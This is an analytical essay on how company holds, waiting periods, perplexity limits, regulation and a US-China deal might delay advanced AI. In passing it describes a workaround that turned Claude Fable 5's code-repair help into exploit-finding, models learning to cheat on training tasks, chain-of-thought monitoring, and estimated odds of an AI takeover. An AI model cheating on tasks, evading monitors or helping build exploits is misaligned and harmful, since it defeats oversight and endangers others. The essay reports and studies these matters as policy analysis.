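The rule, which now causes a delay of a few days a year, would matter much more if AI could build its own successors quickly. If each model could produce a better one in a week, there could be 52 generations in a year without a waiting period. Adding 14 days to each would reduce that to 17, cutting the pace by two-thirds, and would give people two weeks to study every new model before it started on the next.

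### Public release

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos is the clearest example of the gap between what a company has and what the public can use. In an October post on X, quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". METR tested an early version during those months.

| Event in 2026 | Month | Approximate delay |
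|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts holding Mythos back | February | none |
| METR tests an early version | March | 1 month |
| Anthropic announces Mythos and calls it too dangerous for the public | April | 2 months |
| METR publishes its measurement | May | 3 months |
| Anthropic stops holding it back | June | 4 months |

Suppose Mythos had been the first model to reach some standard of human-level ability. It would have had that ability by February, but under the rules of forecasting questions the date would have been later. The date would have been April for Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, when Anthropic first described the model publicly, and June under LEAP's definition of AGI, when the model became commercially available. Anyone who wanted to talk to the model for an hour before judging it would also have had to wait until June, unless they worked for Anthropic or were among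 the few outsiders with access.

A four-month gap is about one doubling of the time horizon, or more at the fastest rate METR has measured. The published record for the 80% horizon roughly doubled when METR added Mythos. LEAP's experts had expected about that much progress to take until the end of the year. When they started answering, Anthropic already had the model, but the result was not yet public. Forecasters who work from public evidence are therefore likely to expect too little progress when companies hold models back, even if they are right about the trend.

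The hold on Mythos cost Anthropic revenue, but it may not have delayed the company's next model, since a company can use a model internally without selling it. The hold may have slowed competitors, especially Chinese ones, that train their models on the answers of American models.

When OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, it had not yet released the model that wrote them. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they couldn't try the model on problems of their own or find out how often it failed.

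The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June was different because the public had already been using the model. The newsletter *AI 173: AI Pauses* describes the suspension on its seventh day. Fable would refuse a plain request to hack a server, but it would repair security flaws in code a user supplied. The user could then use the repair to find the flaw and exploit it. The Trump administration called this a jailbreak and said Fable could come back online when Anthropic had fixed it. So the government was deciding when the suspension would end, regardless of who had taken the model offline.

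According to the newsletter, no such fix is possible. A model that writes secure code well must be able to recognise insecure code, so Anthropic could remove the danger only by making Fable worse at programming. Whether or not that is right, the suspension did not delay the capability or the evidence for it. Anyone who had tested Fable before it went offline still had the results. Anthropic was selling the series again by 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2.

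OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, so if it is at least as capable, the public waited at most about two months longer for that level of ability. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways, and he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5.

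Anthropic's most recent hold is harder to measure. In the November essay, Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. But it had released updated versions of Mythos and Fable three weeks earlier, so the pause must apply to newer models, and nobody outside the company can say how much better those are.

Few of these decisions could have affected Amodei's 2023 forecast, because the period it covered ended in August 2026. The delay to Mythos and the suspension of Fable fell within that period, but they affected only who could use the models. OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning took at most a couple of weeks from the end of it. If no model had met his standard by then, these slowdowns would have done little to explain why.

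### Checking the companies' accounts

Measuring a delay requires the planned date and the actual date, and so far the companies have supplied both. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic's six-week delay. No outsider saw the original November date, none will see the training run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start.

The prospectus gives Anthropic's account some support, because a company that misleads investors there risks legal action. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something. But the prospectus doesn't show that the run would otherwise have started on time. Large projects often slip, and a company whose chips or data weren't ready could honestly describe the extra weeks as time for security work.

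To address the problem of trust, Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving independent evaluators access much like that of employees, which he called the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. OpenAI made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz praises both companies for this but writes that neither is providing the full access it promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic but can't confirm the delay, because its time there ended on 29 October, before the training run was due to start. In future, an evaluator could confirm a delay fairly easily if the company gave it the planned date in advance and later showed it the computer logs.

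The 14-day rule is harder to check because the company decides which research is exempt, and much of the work could be classified either way. For example, a researcher might use the new model to find training tasks that reward cheating. Removing those tasks makes the next model more honest, but also better at the real tasks, because it no longer learns to cheat instead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but his essay doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or record what the model was used for. He also warns in the essay against relying on big technology companies to regulate themselves.

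Critics also suspect commercial motives. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) listed several cynical explanations for why Anthropic and OpenAI were holding models back. The companies might want to shut out competitors or limit their spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run out of computing power. Siegler also thought they might really be frightened by what they saw.

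Anthropic's share listing made its motives harder to judge. The company listed on 19 November, 11 days before the essay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a widely followed index. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors approved of the delay.

The evidence on what a delay costs is better. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so it stands to lose a lot if its next model is late. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt them. But Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it can use chips that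 aren't training a new model to serve paying customers. Six weeks without a large training run might have raised its revenue in the short term.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow frontier AI development alone. It wants the whole industry to act together on everything except admitting evaluators. Its core business plan is to automate AI research, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The pretraining delay goes somewhat further than this suggests, since Anthropic made it without any agreement from others. But Anthropic's business plan gives it a strong reason to keep its delays short.

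For a forecast, a company's motive for delaying a training run matters less than whether the run started later. If Anthropic delayed its training partly to please investors, its next model is still late. Motive matters more for predicting the next delay, because a company that slows down when it is convenient may not do so when it is about to lose its lead.

### A shared limit based on prediction error

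OpenAI has proposed a way to make such decisions less dependent on one company's word. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which suggests that developers agree on limits defined by how well their models predict text.

A model's prediction takes the form of a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Testers can measure its error on material it never saw in training by looking at the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

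log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ to p_N are those probabilities, and N is the number of tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the score. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the approximate scores Pachocki published and the abilities he associates with them. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

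| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

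The changes in the middle column are small compared with the changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, a score that none of them would exceed until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone he mentions is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers reached the agreed milestone, they could move on to the next limit.

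A limit of this kind would apply much earlier than a decision to withhold a release. Developers can measure perplexity while a model is still training and stop the run when it reaches the agreed score, before the model has learned to use tools or anyone has found out what it can do. It would also have an advantage over a limit on computing power, which a company could get around by finding more efficient algorithms. Better algorithms also lower perplexity, so they would bring the company to a perplexity limit sooner. A METR employee, speaking for himself, makes this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

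The delay caused by the limit would depend on how fast monitoring improved. If the new monitoring tools were ready before any developer reached the limit, it would cause no delay. Otherwise the leading company would have to wait while the others caught up, so the leader would lose the most.

The main weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its score. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between the two, had a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. An agreement among developers in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have ruled out GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025. Pachocki suggests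 combining perplexity with other measurements, and any workable limit would surely need them.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Microsoft's AI chief points out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's software splits a document into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.80, a model that predicts the document equally well but splits it into 800 longer tokens will score 1.00, because the same total error is shared among fewer tokens. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but companies would still need a suitable document to test on. OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to its rivals, and a public text would soon end up in everyone's training data.

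The lowest possible score, or floor, is also unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. For OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the removable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in ability, so equal steps between limits would become more and more dangerous.

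The published scores also give some evidence about OpenAI's own pauses. The graph shows steep improvement during 2026, including an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to earlier research and investment, and less to AI doing the research. The August pause couldn't have shown up here, because it affected reinforcement learning. The September pause could have, but OpenAI evidently still had a better model than its newest public one by late November. But the test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it.

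Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up. But he didn't name a first limit or a date for one. On 30 November, in a separate essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, but they also gave no number. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki's proposal also doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify that a company had reached it. Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all have to agree on these points, and any of them could refuse.

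## How far could government restrictions push the date back?

Amodei wants Congress to make limits on AI development compulsory because companies can refuse to join an agreement like the one Pachocki proposed, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The main rules already in force are much weaker. Most govern the release of a model or what its developer must disclose, so they can affect what the public knows about AI without changing its capabilities.

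### Rules already in force

| Rule | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Yes, within the EU |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | No, they require disclosure |
| US federal 30-day review | No | No, it is voluntary |
| White House accord | No | No, it is voluntary |
| US chip export controls | They limit it in China | No |

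The EU has the strongest powers over releases. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. If a model seems to pose a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require its developer to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company could train a model in Texas, use it for its own research and sell it everywhere except Europe, so a European order would mainly change when Europeans could use it.

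American states have concentrated on disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the laws Anthropic supported in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) as transparency legislation, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to WXXI News. Such laws don't slow developers down. Outsiders might even learn of a capability sooner if a developer has to report an incident involving an unreleased model.

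The White House has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order Trump signed in 2026 invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* explains. A company that waited for the review would release its model at most a month late and could keep training its next one in the meantime. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force.

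The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June suggests that the government can keep a model off the market anyway. LawAI, a legal think tank, calls it a serious problem when officials rely on powers not designed for frontier AI that give the company no due process. It wants Congress to pass legislation to fix this as soon as possible.

Export controls restrict the computing power available for training only for developers in China, so they can't delay the date on which an American company first reaches a standard. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and finds that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. It isn't clear how much of that lag the controls have caused. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would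 probably have fewer chips even without the controls.

No published study appears to have measured how much any rule in the table has delayed an AI capability. Estimates of delay exist only for rules that nobody has adopted yet.

### A legal waiting period

Amodei's proposal of 30 November would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. He compares the rule to the control rods that keep the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

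Suppose a company produces such a model every four months, or about 120 days. If work on the next model can't start until the wait is over, a 60-day wait lengthens each cycle by half, to 180 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by three-quarters, to 210 days.

The real effect should be much smaller because researchers would still have the previous model, as under Anthropic's 14-day rule. If the new model would have made their work 30% faster, they lose about 14 days of progress during a 60-day wait and about 21 during a 90-day wait, which lengthens the cycle by 12–17%. If it would have doubled their pace, they lose 30 to 45 days.

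Two analyses estimate the total delay these losses would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland is a forecaster. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model of how AI would speed up AI research. The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, and the last column gives Gould and Bostock's results.

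| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

Later milestones are delayed more because the company has to wait again after each new model. But a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about two waiting periods in total, because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September.

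The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same group's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his medians are. He generously assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid Amodei's version by improving its models in many steps too small to count.

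Even the 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted causes a longer delay in this modelling than its postponed training run. Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A short wait after every model can therefore cause more delay than a longer one-time pause.

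Some critics think even 90 days is far too short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer.

Another part of Amodei's plan could cause a longer delay. He wants the government to be able to block a model's internal training and use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also suggests tying the pace of development to safety. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could stop them from training or deploying models beyond a certain level until their safeguards improve. UA.News reports that he prefers the second approach and would let a regulator set the levels. Nobody can calculate the delay without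 knowing those levels.

### The AI Futures Project's options

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for domestic regulation, which it calls tentative. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had called for government help in pacing AI development.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in improving frontier models, for example by reserving all of the companies' computing power for outside customers. According to the project, this would need almost no preparation, but would be a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

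Under another option, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check these shares. One loophole is that a company could sell computing power to a customer who used it to generate training data, and then buy the data back. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

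Safety research is hard to define because much of it also makes models more capable. The project would make companies publish the code and results of work they count as safety research, with a few exceptions for details such as model design, instead of asking auditors to decide what qualifies. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in work they had to publish, which would make their findings less relevant. The project suggests an initial safety share of about 5%, to be raised if the rules work.

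To model the effect, the project assumed that both minimums began once AI had reached the project's Automated Coder milestone, and that the published safety work helped capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. The company would then have the equivalent of 10% for capabilities research, a fivefold cut if it had been using 50% before.

A rough estimate based on figures from Whitfill and colleagues is that, after such a cut, a model trained with a fifth of the computing power would have a time horizon about half as long. That would put the company one doubling behind, or about four months at recent rates. The total delay would be longer, because experiments would also have a fifth of the computing power and algorithms would improve more slowly.

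The length of the delay depends on how much researchers need large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically. However, people did most of the research behind those improvements. Once a company relies on AI researchers, a limit on computing power also limits how many of them it can run, so the rule would probably slow progress more after Automated Coder than Barnett's evidence suggests.

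The project's third option is a much stricter version of the waiting period, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. If we again assume that a new model appears every four months, nine-month-old models would be a little over two generations behind. If each generation makes research 10% faster, researchers would work at about 81% of the pace they could reach with the newest model, and a year's progress would take about 15 months. At 30% per generation, the pace would be about 55%, and a year's progress would take nearly 22 months. These estimates somewhat overstate the delay, because slower progress would also mean fewer new generations in any nine months.

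People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to oppose the nine-month rule, because if they are right it would have little downside. The public would also probably get to use each model before the company used it for research, the reverse of what happened with Claude Mythos. In the project's modelling, the nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the minimum shares while AI was less capable, and slower progress later. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide whether a particular use of a model counted as AI research. The project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice.

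The last option would require each company to keep the chance that its work leads to an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, below a limit such as 1% a month. The project derives the 1% figure from an example in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It estimates that regulation could reduce the chance of a takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

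The project points out that this limit is far higher than the standard for aircraft, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The limit also can't be converted into a delay in advance, because a company might not have to slow down at all if it could show its work was safe, but might otherwise have to stop for years.

In August the project called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but said it needed preparation. By the end of November, two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, were arguing against regulating models case by case. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". The same objection applies to Amodei's preferred way of pacing development, which depends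 on someone judging whether safeguards are good enough.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would make restrictions conditional. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face pressure to move resources elsewhere, for instance into new applications of existing AI. If no company crossed one, the plan might cause no delay at all. IFP warns that slowing down has downsides too, because more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures.

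Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that aggressive restrictions should begin by roughly the time of Automated Coder, for which their median dates range from 2027 to 2030, but they disagree about whether to begin now. Starting now would mainly delay Automated Coder, while starting when it arrives would affect only what comes after it. If the best models could already converse like an educated person by August 2026, both options would come too late to change when AI first met that standard. Restrictions that began at Automated Coder would delay AI with the full range of an educated adult's abilities only if some of those abilities, such as lasting memory, were still missing by then.

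### An agreement with China

A restriction that also applied to China could last much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, but that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such an agreement. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

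Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe Plan A alongside an interview with Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train models, and rivals and other countries could catch up. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AI that outperforms top experts. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have paid work. The plan would therefore delay superintelligence by roughly a decade, but AI would still surpass educated adults, and then experts, years before 2040.

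The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, so it should have a modest effect on an unconditional median. Suppose that at full speed there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of year three, 60% by year four and 70% by year five, and that Plan A would prevent it through year five. A 5% chance of Plan A then moves the median back by about three months, and a 20% chance by about 15 months.

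In the scenario discussed in the interview, a president chooses Plan A in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is a substantial chance that the process the agreement is meant to prevent would already be under way.

An agreement could also collapse and leave a large overhang. Kokotajlo points out that companies resuming the race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. To prevent this, Plan A would have both sides destroy the data centres built since the agreement began. Neither government seems likely to do so just when it has stopped trusting the other, though the threat of losing those data centres might help preserve the agreement.

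Each side would also need to know that the other was complying. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares Amodei's proposed speed limit with the SALT arms-control agreements, which he had offered as a model. SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count. But from outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks just like one answering users' questions. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

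Plan A replies that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which governments could declare and inspect. It estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. It also argues that a secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up. This is a reasonable answer for the 2030s, but the AI Futures Project says that much of the hardware still needs development. If the two governments had to act without that hardware, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips.

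Compliance with a purely American rule is easier to check. Auditors could work inside the companies, whistleblowers could report violations, and the government could punish violators. But these measures would not reassure the Chinese government or let the US government check what Chinese companies were doing.

### Would China catch up?

The most influential argument against American restrictions is that China would take the lead. Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

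This argument is strongest if Chinese developers would keep up their present pace whatever American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt that. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, but IFP estimates that America's advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies close about 6.5 months of that gap through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones.

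Without distillation, China would be about 13 months behind instead of seven. Chinese developers also save money by waiting for American companies to prove that a technique works, and by buying specialised training data after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead is about two months longer than the public record shows, because American companies hold back their best models.

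The AI Futures Project's estimates support the same conclusion. It estimates that an American lead of four to eight months would last about a year if American companies halted. This implies that Chinese developers on their own would advance at between a third and two-thirds of their present pace. The United States could therefore slow to about half speed for some time without losing much of its lead.

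ChinaTalk similarly expects that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release, which postpone only the public's access, might even preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

The evidence for these estimates is limited. IFP based its figure for distillation partly on experiments by DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk describes the useful evidence as scarce. American companies are getting better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, China will fall further behind but also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China less.

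A larger lead might not make American politicians more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead would be far enough. Chinese models have consistently trailed over the past year, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up. She argues that the fear of losing a race would persist at almost any measured lead, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

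### Washington and Beijing

Trump has shown little interest in slowing AI down. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of Amodei's September essay, and that he has also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". The newspaper describes a mathematical model of a race between two powers, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the belief that whoever wins AI wins is the biggest factor making an agreement irrational. In the same model, a country that is behind stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but a shortage of chips does not make it stop.

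In September the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and a continuing dialogue on AI, but neither limits development. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

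The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would delay AI more than any other bill in Congress. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations, which could take months or many years.

Other bills have more bipartisan support but would do less to slow development. In the summer, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would also override some state laws. They then introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, one of several bipartisan proposals for overseeing frontier AI that Fortune (2026) described in August. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three further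 bills, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, which would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei wants Congress to pass all three to give American companies more room to slow down.

No bill yet contains Amodei's waiting period, and some critics doubt that Anthropic will fight for one that does. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill the company has lobbied for is an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. After the draft leaked, a leading Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. Lotz reports that Amodei now says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

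Democrats will have more power in Washington from January 2027, after large gains in the midterm elections, and calls for restrictions are growing. But Trump remains president until January 2029, and until then any binding limit needs either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. The AI Futures Project's earliest median date for Automated Coder is 2027, before his term ends.
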